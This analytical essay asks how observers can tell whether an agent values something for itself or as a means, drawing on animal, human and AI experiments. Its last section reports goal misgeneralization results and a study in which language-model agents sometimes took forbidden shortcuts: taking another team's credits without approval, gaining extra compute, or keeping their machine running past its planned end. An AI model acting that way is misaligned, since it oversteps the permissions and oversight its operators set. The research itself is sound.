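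Bussell and colleagues found that mice cared less about information when the wait was shorter. This could be because they dislike uncertainty and a shorter wait leaves less of it to avoid, or because they enjoy anticipating the outcome and have less time to do it. The finding therefore doesn't settle the matter either. Bad outcomes are a better test, because an animal that dislikes uncertainty should want early news of an electric shock, while one that seeks pleasant anticipation should prefer not to think about it.

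Animals and people may seek information they cannot use both to reduce uncertainty and to see cues that promise a reward. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, studied which cues monkeys looked for when looking earned them nothing, and concluded that the monkeys had both motives. *To know or not to know?*, a review of such experiments in animals, describes evidence that monkeys and people want information more when uncertainty is higher, which supports the first motive but does not rule out the second.

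If a mouse gives something up for information because having it makes the wait enjoyable, the information is a means to that enjoyment rather than an end in itself. The experimenters made the information useless for getting water, but they couldn't remove its effect on how the mouse felt. An observer could correctly measure that an animal would give up 1.25 points to see the information, and still be wrong about whether it wanted the information itself or the enjoyment.

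### Habits and misunderstandings

Outside the laboratory, an animal that learns early where food is can usually act on that information. It could therefore carry a habit of seeking information into a task where information is useless. Bussell's mice had even practiced such a habit during five to eight weeks of training, when they used the smell at the center port to learn which way to go for water.

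An old habit of choosing a particular target cannot explain the preference. The colors and smells were arbitrary, and both the monkeys and the mice switched targets when the researchers changed which one gave information. A more general habit of seeking out anything informative could still explain the preference, because it would lead to the same switch.

The simplest kind of cached value does not explain the preference for the informative gamble, though. An agent that stores only how much water each choice has brought would, after enough practice, value the informative gamble at about 3.75 and the other at about 5, so it would choose the other. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that standard learning models of dopamine neurons give the agent no reason to seek advance information, and that one popular learning method even makes the agent averse to it. Something besides the average amount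 of water must therefore have made the informative gamble attractive.

Repeated trials are less useful for ruling out a conditioned reinforcer. Conditioned reinforcers fade when no reward follows them, but in the monkeys' task a large drink always followed the good-news symbol, so each appearance renewed its value. A preference could therefore last for weeks under these conditions without being terminal.

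The animals may also have misunderstood the task. Researchers cannot tell an animal that information will not bring it more water, so they have to judge from its other behavior whether it knows what each choice leads to. The mice started licking as soon as they entered the uninformative port but waited for the smell at the informative port, so they evidently knew that the smell there would be informative. This does not show that they knew the information was useless, since an animal could understand every signal and still expect that knowing more would help it later.

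### The price of holding a decision right

It is harder to measure how much people value control itself, because whoever decides usually gets a better result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, solved this problem by first letting people choose between keeping and giving up control, and later offering them the same payoffs without control.

1. The experimenters pair a participant with a partner. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two projects and decides how much effort to put into it. More effort costs more but gives the project a better chance of success. The two people earn different amounts from each project, so they may disagree about which is better.
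2. The participant chooses the project and effort she would want if she kept the right. She also states the lowest effort at which she would let her partner decide. The partner makes his own choice without seeing this minimum, and his choice counts only if his effort reaches it.
3. At her stated minimum, she should be exactly as willing to give up the right as to keep it. Each option amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs.
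4. In a later part of the experiment, she sees the same two lotteries, but there is no longer anything to decide. For each, she states the smallest certain payment that she would accept instead of playing it.

If she cares only about the payoffs, she should ask for the same payment in both cases, because she treated the two options as equally good in the first part. If she values the decision right itself, she will have given it up only for a better lottery, and she will now ask for more money for that lottery. The difference between the two payments is what the right was worth to her apart from its results.

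In the key example, a woman can use the key herself, with a 60% chance of getting 10 points, or hand it to a partner who would get them for her. She hands it over only if his chance of success is at least 70%. Later, someone offers her a 60% chance of 10 points and a 70% chance of 10 points as plain lotteries. If she goes by the averages, she values them at 6 and 7 points, so she was willing to give up 1 point, or about 17% of the value of her own attempt, to keep the key.

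Bartling and colleagues found that participants demanded a premium for giving up control. On average, the lotteries they required in exchange were worth about 17% more to them than the lotteries they faced when they kept it. A large majority placed a positive value on keeping control, and the premium was larger when more money was at stake.

The comparison controls for caution, generosity and envy. A cautious person dislikes risk in both parts of the experiment, and her certain payments already reflect that dislike. The lotteries in the second part also pay another participant what the partner would have earned, so generosity or envy should affect both parts in the same way. The design depends on people taking the chances at face value in the first part. If the woman with the key felt that her own 60% chance was luckier than anyone else's, she would demand a better lottery in exchange even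 if she cared only about the 10 points.

People might also set a high minimum for their partner out of habit, because haggling has taught them to ask for more than they would accept. They gain nothing by it here, because the partner never sees the minimum and so cannot respond to it. An experimenter could reduce this problem by letting people practice until they had seen what they lose by setting the minimum too high.

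*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports a later experiment, run in France and Japan, that distinguished three possible motives for valuing control: a desire for independence from other people, a desire for power and a desire for self-reliance. The woman with the key might object to a partner deciding about her points, enjoy deciding about his, or want her result to depend on what she does herself. Participants in both countries again placed a significant premium on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country.

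Separating motives like this is similar to asking why something is good until the answers run out. The first experiment removed the money that control brings, and people still paid for control. The second separated three other reasons for wanting control, and only self-reliance mattered. People might want self-reliance for itself or because it makes them feel competent. An experiment can show that people still value something after certain uses are removed, but the value may still be instrumental if the experimenter missed a use.

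### How a useless thing comes to have a price

None of these experiments shows how the value arose. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* suggests that animals evolved a desire for information because it had long helped them survive. Such a desire would have an instrumental origin but would now be terminal for the mouse, which will give something up for information without needing a further reason.

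Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka offer a more specific version of this idea. Animals learn faster when a cue tells them early that a reward is coming, because they don't have to wait for the reward to find out that they did something right. A brain that learns this way should therefore seek out such cues. The two researchers suggest that the value of information might represent the future reward an animal expects from learning better. If the monkey itself expects that later reward, it still wants information as a means, though the reward comes outside the experiment. If the preference instead evolved because better learning brought more reward, the monkey can want information for its own sake.

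An indifference price does not show why an agent values information. An agent that gives up 1.25 points for a useless look may have had that preference before training, may have acquired it because looking helped on every task, or may still expect looking to help on some later task. To investigate the origin, an experimenter would have to vary the animals' histories, for example by raising one group where early news improves their choices and another where it never does, and then compare how much reward each group gives up for the same useless news. A difference would show that experience affects the value, but it would take a further test to find out whether the first group had come to want news for itself or had only learned to expect it to be useful.

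## If pursuit survives the loss of its payoff, what explains it?

An agent trained on locked doors still fetches the key when the door is open, even though it loses a point by doing so. At least four things could explain this behavior.

The agent may value keys for their own sake, as the bonus planner does, which is the only one of these cases where it has a terminal value for the key. It may be acting on a cached value that it stored when the doors were locked. It may have planned the trip sensibly from an outdated belief that the door was locked. Or it may know that this door is open and take the key in case a later door is locked.

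The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls a desire instrumental if practical reasoning from a belief and another desire produces or sustains it. It calls any other desire *ultimate*, its word for terminal.

The outdated belief and the prudent forecast both fit this account of an instrumental desire. A cached value fits it badly because no belief about the door sustains the agent's choice. On a strict reading, the agent's desire for the key would therefore be ultimate. But the cached value is only an estimate of the reward from fetching a key, and it falls when fetching keys stops leading to reward.

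It is also debatable how the definition applies to a person who first wanted money for what it would buy and now wants it regardless of what it buys. Reasoning produced her desire but no longer sustains it. To predict what she will do with useless coins, we need to know only what sustains the desire now. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that learning from reward can itself produce ultimate desires. A long history of rewards for fetching keys is therefore compatible with all four explanations.

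### What each explanation predicts

An observer can change the agent's situation in four ways. The first is to empty the room behind the door, which devalues the end. The second is to open the door permanently and tell the agent, which breaks the link between the key and the room. The third is to block the usual way to the key, so the agent has to plan a new route. The fourth is to let the agent make useless trips and experience the results.

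| Explanation | The agent learns that the room is empty | The agent hears that the door is open | A wall blocks the usual route to the key | Useless trips bring their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value | keeps fetching | keeps fetching | plans a new route | keeps fetching |
| Cached value | keeps fetching | keeps fetching | has no stored number for a new route | fades over several trips |
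| Outdated belief | stops | stops | plans a new route | stops after a trip or two |
| Prudence | stops if no other use is left | keeps fetching if a later door may be locked | plans a new route if the chance of a use justifies it | fades slowly, or hardly at all |

The entries for a terminal value apply when b is larger than the cost of the trip. The first three tests have to come before any useless trips, because learning from those trips could change the results. For the same reason, experimenters withhold the food when they test a rat.

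An outdated belief is the easiest explanation to check, at least in an agent that understands messages. But the check works only if the agent believes the message. If it thinks the message "the door is open" is only 95% likely to be true, it still sees a 5% chance of needing the key, which puts it in the same position as a prudent agent.

Agents that store predictions instead of values do not fit any single row. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Ida Momennejad and others that looked for such predictions in people. Participants learned that one starting point led in two steps to $10 and another led in two steps to $1. The experimenters then swapped the two amounts for some participants and the paths to those amounts for others, and showed them only the later steps. In both cases the second starting point now led to the $10, although no participant had seen it lead there.

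Someone with a cached value for each starting point would still choose the first one in both conditions, while a planner would switch in both. The participants adapted to both changes, but significantly better when the amounts had changed than when the paths had. They also did worse when a reward appeared in a place they had learned to avoid. Both results suggest that people combine planning with stored predictions of where they usually end up.

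An agent with stored predictions changes its behavior when the room is empty but not when the door is open, so an observer who tried only the empty-room test might wrongly conclude that the agent will leave useless keys alone.

### Why prudence is hard to rule out

gwern's insurance argument, the reply to Alex Turner from the first section, makes prudence a serious rival to a terminal value. In his comment on the version of the argument that Turner posted as TurnTrout, gwern also compares spare computing power to validation checks in new code, which usually catch nothing and sometimes save the day. Asking the agent for its reasons would not help much, since "I might need it" is an honest answer from a prudent agent and a convenient one from an agent that likes having the thing.

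Feedback does not help much either. Suppose an agent has seen 20 doors, one of them locked, and so puts the chance of a locked door at 5%. After 20 more doors, all open, its estimate falls to 2.5%. An agent that has seen 2,000 doors, 100 of them locked, also starts at 5%, but 20 more open doors lower its estimate only to 4.95%. The second agent is right to keep fetching keys, just as a household is right to keep its insurance after a year without a fire. But to an observer who watches it make 20 useless trips, it looks as though it values keys for themselves.

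Testing how many points an agent will give up for the key runs into the same problem. An agent that sees a 5% chance of needing the key for a door with 10 points behind it values the key at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so it will give up as much as 0.5 points to get it. An agent that is certain the door is open, but has a terminal bonus of b = 0.5 for the key, will give up the same amount. Both leave the key if they must give up 1 point to fetch it and take it if they must give up only 0.4, and their choices match at every other amount too.

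### Changing what is behind the door

The agents behave differently when the observer changes the number of points behind the door. If there are 100, the prudent agent will give up as many as 0.05 × 100 = 5 points for the key. The agent with the bonus will still give up no more than 0.5, because it is certain that it can get the 100 points without a key.

If W is the worth of what is behind the door and p is the chance that the agent gives to needing the key, then the most it will give up is

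price = b + p × W

The price plotted against W is a straight line. Its slope is the believed chance of a use, and its intercept, the price when W is zero, is the terminal bonus. An agent can have both, such as a believed 3% chance of a use and a bonus of 0.2. This slope-and-intercept test is arithmetic on the key example, not an established experimental method.

| Worth of what is behind the door | Price with p = 5%, b = 0 | Price with p = 0, b = 0.5 | Price with p = 3%, b = 0.2 |
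|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

All three agents give the same price at W = 10, the only worth they met in training. Prices at two values of W are enough to tell them apart. For the third agent, the price rises by 2.7 when W rises by 90, so the slope is 0.03. At W = 10, that slope accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5-point price, and the other 0.2 must be the bonus.

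The same line also describes an agent with an outdated belief. If the agent wrongly thinks the door is locked, its p is 1, so its price rises by one point for every point added to the value of what is behind the door. When the agent learns the truth, its price falls to b.

The test assumes that changing W doesn't change p. But people lock up valuable things, and an agent might expect them to. Suppose it thinks a door with 100 points behind it has a 10% chance of being locked, and a door with 10 points behind it has a 5% chance. It would then give up at most 10 points for the first key and 0.5 for the second. A line fitted to these two values has an intercept of about −0.56, so the observer would conclude that the agent dislikes keys, even though b is zero.

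The test also assumes that the agent values ten times as many points ten times as much. Suppose it values each point beyond the first 50 half as much. The 100 points are then worth 75 to it, and with a p of 5% it will give up 3.75 for the key. The line through 0.5 and 3.75 has an intercept of about 0.14, which the observer could mistake for a small terminal bonus. The observer can avoid both mistakes by emptying the room and measuring how much the agent will give up for the key when W = 0, instead of extending a line to that point.

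A harder problem is that the observer may control only one of the key's possible uses. An agent that sees a 2% chance of another locked door with 10 points behind it will give up 0.2 points for a key even when the nearest room is empty. The amount it will give up at W = 0 then includes those 0.2 points, which look just like a bonus. An observer could probably list a key's few uses and empty every room, but money and computing time have too many uses to list completely.

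One way around this is to remove any future chance to use the thing, as with the traveller who is about to fly home with coins that no bank will change. An agent that knows the episode will end in this room has no reason to save the key for later doors. But the observer has to convince the agent that the episode will end there, and a very short episode can also make a terminal value hard to detect. If the agent gets its bonus for each step on which it holds the key, ending the episode early removes most of the bonus along with the later doors.

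### When a cached value looks like a bonus

A cached value can also produce an intercept. In the price test, the cached agent gives up to about 10 points for a useless key. If the observer announces that there are now 100 points behind the door, or none, the stored value doesn't change until the agent makes new trips. The most it will give up is therefore about 10 points at every W, the same as for a planner with b = 10 that knows the door is open.

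A recent system of simulated human characters shows how a habit can act as a constant in this way. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, give each character a memory of habits, chosen from a collection of 571 everyday ones, and a planner that uses a language model to predict what each action would lead to. The character then takes the action with the strongest overall drive:

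drive = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habit strength

Both the planned value and the habit strength lie between 0 and 1. The weight w is smaller when the character is stressed, tired or distracted.

Suppose that w is 0.6 and that fetching a key has a habit strength of 0.5. The habit adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the drive, whatever is behind the door. It can make up for a shortfall of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or a third, in the planned value. In a price test, that third would look like a terminal bonus. If stress lowers w to 0.4, the habit can make up for 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. A real bonus would be part of the planned value, so its measured size would not change with stress. An observer could distract the agent and see whether the intercept moves. This works for agents built on such a rule, but Bao and colleagues chose the rule to make their characters believable, so the rule is weak evidence about habits in general.

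Blocking the usual route is a more direct test. Suppose a wall blocks the corridor to the key, and the only other route is through a side room the agent has never had a reason to enter. A planner with b = 10 predicts that the side room leads to a key, and goes through it if the detour loses it fewer than 10 points. The cached agent has a high value stored for the old trip and none for the side room, so its stored values don't lead it there. A prudent agent also plans the detour if its forecast justifies losing those points, and changing W then distinguishes it from the planner with the bonus.

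An agent without a terminal value can still pass this test if it stores a value estimate for holding a key as well as one for making the trip. If it can look far enough ahead to see that the side room leads to a key, it takes the detour, much as Parkinson's rats pressed a new lever for a cue associated with food they no longer wanted. To tell the difference, the observer has to let the agent keep making useless trips, because the stored estimate would eventually fall and a terminal bonus would not.

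An agent can also fail the test despite having a terminal value. Suppose an agent's own reward function gives it 2 points for every key, but it learns only by trial and error and never plans. At first it ignores the side room, just as the cached agent does. If it happens to wander through the room and find the key, it gains 2 points and loses 1 for the trip, so its stored number for the new route settles at 1 and it keeps taking that route. Without the points for the key, the number would settle at −1. A failure on the first attempt therefore shows only that the agent did not plan.

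gwern's doubts about the word "intrinsic" bear on this case. He argues that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and simply act. A muscle fires when it gets the signal, without any further reason, but the movement still serves a purpose of the whole body. A stored number that sends an agent towards keys is like the muscle. It responds to the key alone, but whether the agent as a whole wants keys as a means depends on whether the rest of the agent can overrule or revise the number when keys stop being useful.

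### Batson's experiments on helping

The remaining difficulty is a belief in a thing's usefulness that no message or experience can revise. Philosophers and psychologists have met this problem in a much older debate about whether people ever want to help others for the others' sake. *Psychological egoism* holds that all of a person's ultimate desires are self-interested, so any wish to help is a means to a self-interested end. *Psychological altruism* holds that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being.

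According to a story of John Aubrey's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes, an egoist, once gave money to a beggar, as an altruist could also have done. Hobbes explained that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it.

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson looked for situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior. As In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, he and others varied whether helping was the best way to remove the other person's need or the best way to reach one of the helper's own goals. The most popular egoistic explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress. If so, they should help less when they have an easier way to relieve it. To run the same test in the example of the key, the observer would leave a window open next to the locked door. An agent that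 wants only what is inside would climb through the window and leave the key.

Batson and four colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Forty-four female students each watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, getting electric shocks while she worked on a task. The video was actually a recording of an actor. After two rounds Elaine looked badly shaken, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half the participants could leave at that point if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching.

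The researchers had varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. The answers were either very similar to the participant's own or very different, because the researchers assumed that people feel more empathy for someone like themselves.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 offered to help | 7 of 11 |
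| High empathy | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The women with low empathy behaved as egoism predicts: most helped when refusing meant watching more shocks, but few helped when they could leave. Nearly all the women with high empathy helped, even when they could leave. The groups were small. If being able to leave made no difference to the women with low empathy, two or fewer of their nine helpers would fall in the group that could leave about 4% of the time by chance. Among the women who could leave, 2 with low empathy helped, compared with 10 with high empathy, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

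Ten years later, *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) reviewed the tests up to then and found "impressive support" for the claim that empathy produces altruistic motivation. But someone with high empathy may expect to keep thinking about Elaine and feeling bad after leaving the room, in which case helping is still the best way to relieve their own distress.

Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this objection in 2009. They told participants that a training technique would either erase or strengthen their memory of a person in need. Participants with high empathy were still very willing to help when they expected to forget. This counts against the explanation that they helped because they believed they would otherwise feel bad later, since people who expect to forget the person have little reason to expect lasting distress. The result would not count against that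 explanation if the belief were one that evidence could not change.

### Could evolution have made helping a means?

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson thought that evolutionary theory could settle the question where experiments had not. Stich (2006) sets out and criticizes their argument in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*. Human children need years of care, so natural selection must have given parents some reliable motive to provide it. That motive could be altruistic, an ultimate desire for the child to do well. Or parents could provide care because they feel bad when the child is in trouble, which is consistent with *hedonism*, the form of egoism on which people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. Sober and Wilson argue that the altruistic motive would be more reliable and is therefore more likely to have evolved.

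Stich finds three of Sober and Wilson's reasons unpersuasive. The first two are that a parent's distress would not always match the child's need, and that evolution would have had to make the distress strong enough to outweigh other pleasures. Stich replies that both problems also apply to fear. Fear of a tiger has to be much stronger than fear of stubbing a toe while running away, and evolution made it so. The third reason is that two motives are safer than one, so parents probably have an altruistic motive alongside any hedonistic one. But backups use resources, and animals often evolve without them, which is why people have no spare heart or liver.

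Sober and Wilson's fourth reason is stronger and depends on the difference between a terminal and an instrumental value. A hedonistic parent looks after her child because she believes it will make her feel better. If it doesn't, she should begin to lose the belief, and with it the desire to help. Her desire would last only if she were, in their words, "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruistic parent doesn't need this belief, so disappointment cannot undermine her desire.

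Stich objects that an instrumental belief may survive when the expected payoff doesn't come. A parent who helps and feels no better may conclude that she chose the wrong way to help, and still believe that another way of helping would have relieved her. Likewise, an agent whose key does not turn might conclude that it has picked up the wrong key. Still, Stich calls the argument powerful and original, and grants that many things could undermine such a belief and that losing it could end parental care altogether.

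He answers that contrary evidence might not undermine the belief. Much of what guides people's behavior is belief-like but barely responds to evidence. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers rely on grammatical rules that they cannot state, and they keep using those rules even if they hold mistaken theories about them. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that children are born with simple assumptions about objects and numbers, which still affect people's performance after they learn better theories. Stich calls such states *sub-doxastic*, meaning below the level of belief.

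Suppose that "If I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is one of these states. Combined with the parent's desire to avoid feeling bad, it still produces a desire to help. That desire is instrumental, because she wants to help only as a way to avoid feeling bad. But it will persist however often she helps and feels bad anyway, so it is as dependable as an altruistic desire. Stich concludes that reliability would not lead evolution to favor altruism, and that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open whether parents are egoists or altruists.

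This depends on counting a desire as instrumental when a sub-doxastic state sustains it. Stich calls that the natural answer, and it fits the usual definition, but someone could object that a state that doesn't respond to any evidence is hardly a belief about usefulness. The objection is less convincing because the state affects behavior in ways beyond sustaining the desire.

His two versions of hedonism also differ in how well they survive Batson's kind of test. In one, the parent's fixed belief is that she will feel bad unless she helps, so an easy way out does not tempt her and she helps just as an altruist would. In the other, she already feels bad, and her fixed belief is that helping will end the feeling. That belief leaves room for other remedies, so if she thinks a walk would make her feel better with less trouble, she has a reason to take one. Her desire to help would still arise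 every time, as Stich says, but she might choose the easier option instead. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore keeps some of its force against this second version.

### Telling a fixed belief from a terminal value

In the key example, a fixed belief would be a p that stays at 1. The agent goes on treating the key as the only way to what is behind the door, whatever the observer says and however many open doors it walks through. If what is behind the door is worth 10 points, the agent will give up as many as 10 points for a key. A planner with b = 10 that knows the door is open will do the same, and being told the truth or making repeated useless trips won't change its behavior either. The fixed belief therefore looks the same as a terminal value in three columns of the table of predictions: being told, planning a new route and getting feedback.

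The two agents differ in the remaining column, where they learn that the room is empty. The agent with the fixed belief then expects the key to lead to nothing and will give up no points for it. It would give up as many as 5 points for the key if the room held 5, and as many as 100 if the room held 100. The bonus planner will give up as many as 10 in every case. The first agent cannot revise its belief that the key leads to the room, but it can still learn what the room is worth, and it values the key accordingly.

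The corresponding test on a parent would change how much her own feelings matter to her. Suppose a drug left her feeling bad about her child's trouble but made her stop minding the feeling. A hedonistic parent would still be sure that she will feel bad unless she helps, but she would no longer have a reason to prevent it. An altruistic parent would help as before. A real drug would probably be too crude for this test, because it might make her indifferent to the child as well as to her own distress. Batson instead varied how easily people could escape, which changes which actions relieve distress but not how much the distress matters. Here, the parent's belief that she will feel bad unless she helps is already fixed.

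The test also fails if the value the agent places on the end is fixed along with its belief. Suppose the agent with the fixed belief treats the room as holding 10 points even after seeing the bare floor. It would then give up at most 1 × 10 = 10 points at every door it ever meets, and so would the planner with b = 10. A hedonistic parent may be similar, since avoiding pain is supposed to be her terminal value and an experimenter has few ways to make pain matter less to her. If evolution had fixed both what she expects from helping and how much that matters to her, none of her choices would show whether she cared about her child as a means or as an end.

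## What have tests on artificial agents found?

One advantage of testing artificial agents rather than rats is that the researcher knows exactly what the trainer rewarded. Some of the tests are very close to the key example. The earliest come from research on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainer rewarded.

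### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested two years earlier. The agent picks up keys by touching them. If it touches a chest while holding any keys, it opens the chest and uses up one key. It earns rewards only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless.

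In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it has. Langosco and colleagues describe the goal it learned as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent achieved it more often than it earned a reward.

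Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in 2025. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most 3 chests in either kind. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing ones. In another of their games, where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese rather than the dish it usually lies on, about 1% was enough.

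Training against an opponent that picks the mazes with the largest regret gave mixed results in this game. Calculating regret requires the best possible result in a maze. One version of the most flexible opponent estimated this as the best result any agent had achieved there so far. With only three chests to find, good results seldom happened by chance, so the estimates were poor and the agents did worse than with standard training. When the researchers computed the best possible result exactly, the same method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 was initially distinguishing.

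An agent can also keep pursuing a means, but less strongly than before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which an agent gets 1 point for each apple, loses 1 point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes shifted somewhat from shields to apples in the test, but it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether shields had become an end for this agent.

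### What the key collector had learned

Neither an outdated belief nor prudence explains the key collecting very well, because in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues the agent sees the whole maze, including the number of chests, and spare keys have no later use. But the network may never have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, because the comparison made no difference in training. If so, it would act as if keys were scarce whatever it saw, much like a person with one of the belief-like states Stich describes that do not respond to evidence.

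The simplest kind of cached value, a stored number for one familiar trip, does not explain the results either. The agent found its way to the keys even though every test maze was new, which it could not have done with only such a number. However, a network can learn to move towards anything that looks like a key, in any maze, without predicting what will follow. An agent with this cached value for keys in general would pass the test of blocking its usual route, so that test is less informative for neural networks than for the simple agents in the key example.

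Letting the agent make useless trips is also less informative. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent without any training on the new mazes, so it could not learn that spare keys were useless. With further training, it would probably have stopped collecting them, but so would an agent with a terminal bonus. The prediction that a terminal value survives useless trips depends on the agent's own reward function staying fixed while its estimates change. But in a network like this one, the trainer's updates can change any parameter that contributes to the behavior, whether it works as an estimate or as a bonus.

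The test also shows little about how much the agent valued keys, because the agent lost only time by collecting a spare one. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of the next chest by about 2%. Even a very small bonus for the key would make the agent take the detour.

A related experiment suggests that such a network may encode two different sets of values. The training method gives it two outputs, a policy and a value estimate that training uses to improve the policy. In a game called CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The value estimate was high near the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had steered the agent towards the states with the highest value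 estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Instead, it walked through all 114 times it reached the wall.

So the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to favor the wall. The agent was neither planning to reach the wall nor following its stored estimate of the wall's value. Langosco and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for keys and chests, but they used the same kind of network there, so the agent's tendency to go for keys could also be a stored tendency to act, which is even further from a terminal value than a stored estimate is.

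Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization does not settle what kind of value an agent has. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function. In the second, it is following a fixed rule that chooses each move from what it observes. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

p(path | pursuing some reward) > p(path | following some fixed rule)

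One test of the definition used paths generated in a grid world. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The method can therefore tell competent pursuit from confusion. But the cached agent, the bonus planner and an agent with an outdated belief would all go efficiently to a useless key, so the method would classify all three as goal-directed.

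These small networks learned only to play maze and platform games, so they are very unlikely to have behaved differently because they recognized a test. With language models, that is a real possibility.

### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model that had not been trained on the task. Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a maze and asked it for one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It seldom left the shortest path, but 75% of the moves that left it went towards the key.

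The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong move would go towards the key. In an open grid, up to two of the four directions bring the agent closer to the key, so chance alone could explain a good part of the figure.

Arghal and colleagues also built a maze with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% of control runs without it, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each. On average, the squares it visited with and without the key overlapped by only about two-thirds. This suggests that the key changed its route, although two runs of the same maze would also differ because the model's choices were partly random. A more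 direct test would compare how often the model took the key's path with the key there and with it removed.

These results count against a strong terminal value for keys. The instructions asked for as few steps as possible, and in the mazes without a door the model did not pick up the key in 83% of runs. A planner whose bonus for getting the key was larger than the loss from the detour would have fetched it every time. A small bonus combined with occasional mistakes would still fit the results, particularly in the maze with two paths, where getting the key added no steps. To measure such a bonus, the researchers could place the key one, two or four steps off the path and see how quickly the pickup rate falls.

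Prudence should not explain why the model picks up the key, because it can see the whole maze and no door can appear later. A mistaken belief is a more plausible explanation. The instructions stress that the agent needs the key to open a door, so a model that takes the maze for a puzzle might reasonably suspect that the key is there for a reason. Recognizing a test would then make the model more likely to pick up the key, even if it placed no value on keys.

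Arghal and colleagues suggest that the pull comes from associations the model learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This would be like a cached value, except that the model would have acquired it from text about other tasks rather than from its own rewards in this one. A test could replace the key with an object that has no such associations, such as a stone, and leave the lines about keys out of the instructions. If the model ignored the stone, the key's appearance or the instructions about it would explain the pull better than a general attraction to objects.

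### When a shortcut stops being useful

Language models can read about a new situation, so researchers can change the reason for a behavior without retraining. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The official procedure is to scale it down and ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut gives the agent more computing time or keeps its machine running past the planned end.

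Each task has eight versions. The researchers ran ten models three times on every version of every task, for 1,680 runs in total and 210 per version. The models took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts below are calculated from the total and the differences between versions that the researchers report.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: forbidden, useful, official procedure works | 4 |
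| The same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| The same, but the rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the framing is existential | 3 |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | 17 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | 1 |
| The shortcut is forbidden, but the official procedure is blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was allowed, the models took it 17 times if it was useful and once if it was not. The version where it was not useful is close to the key example with the door open and the key offered at no penalty. An agent that valued extra resources or continued operation for their own sake, or had a cached value for them, would take the shortcut in both versions, so the result counts against both explanations of the 17 cases. It also counts against an outdated belief that the shortcut was useful, because a model with that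 belief would have taken it about as often when it was useless.

The evidence that the models were not prudent is weaker. A prudent agent might take free credits in case it needed them later, and almost none of the models did. But these tasks are short and self-contained, so the models had little reason to expect to need credits later.

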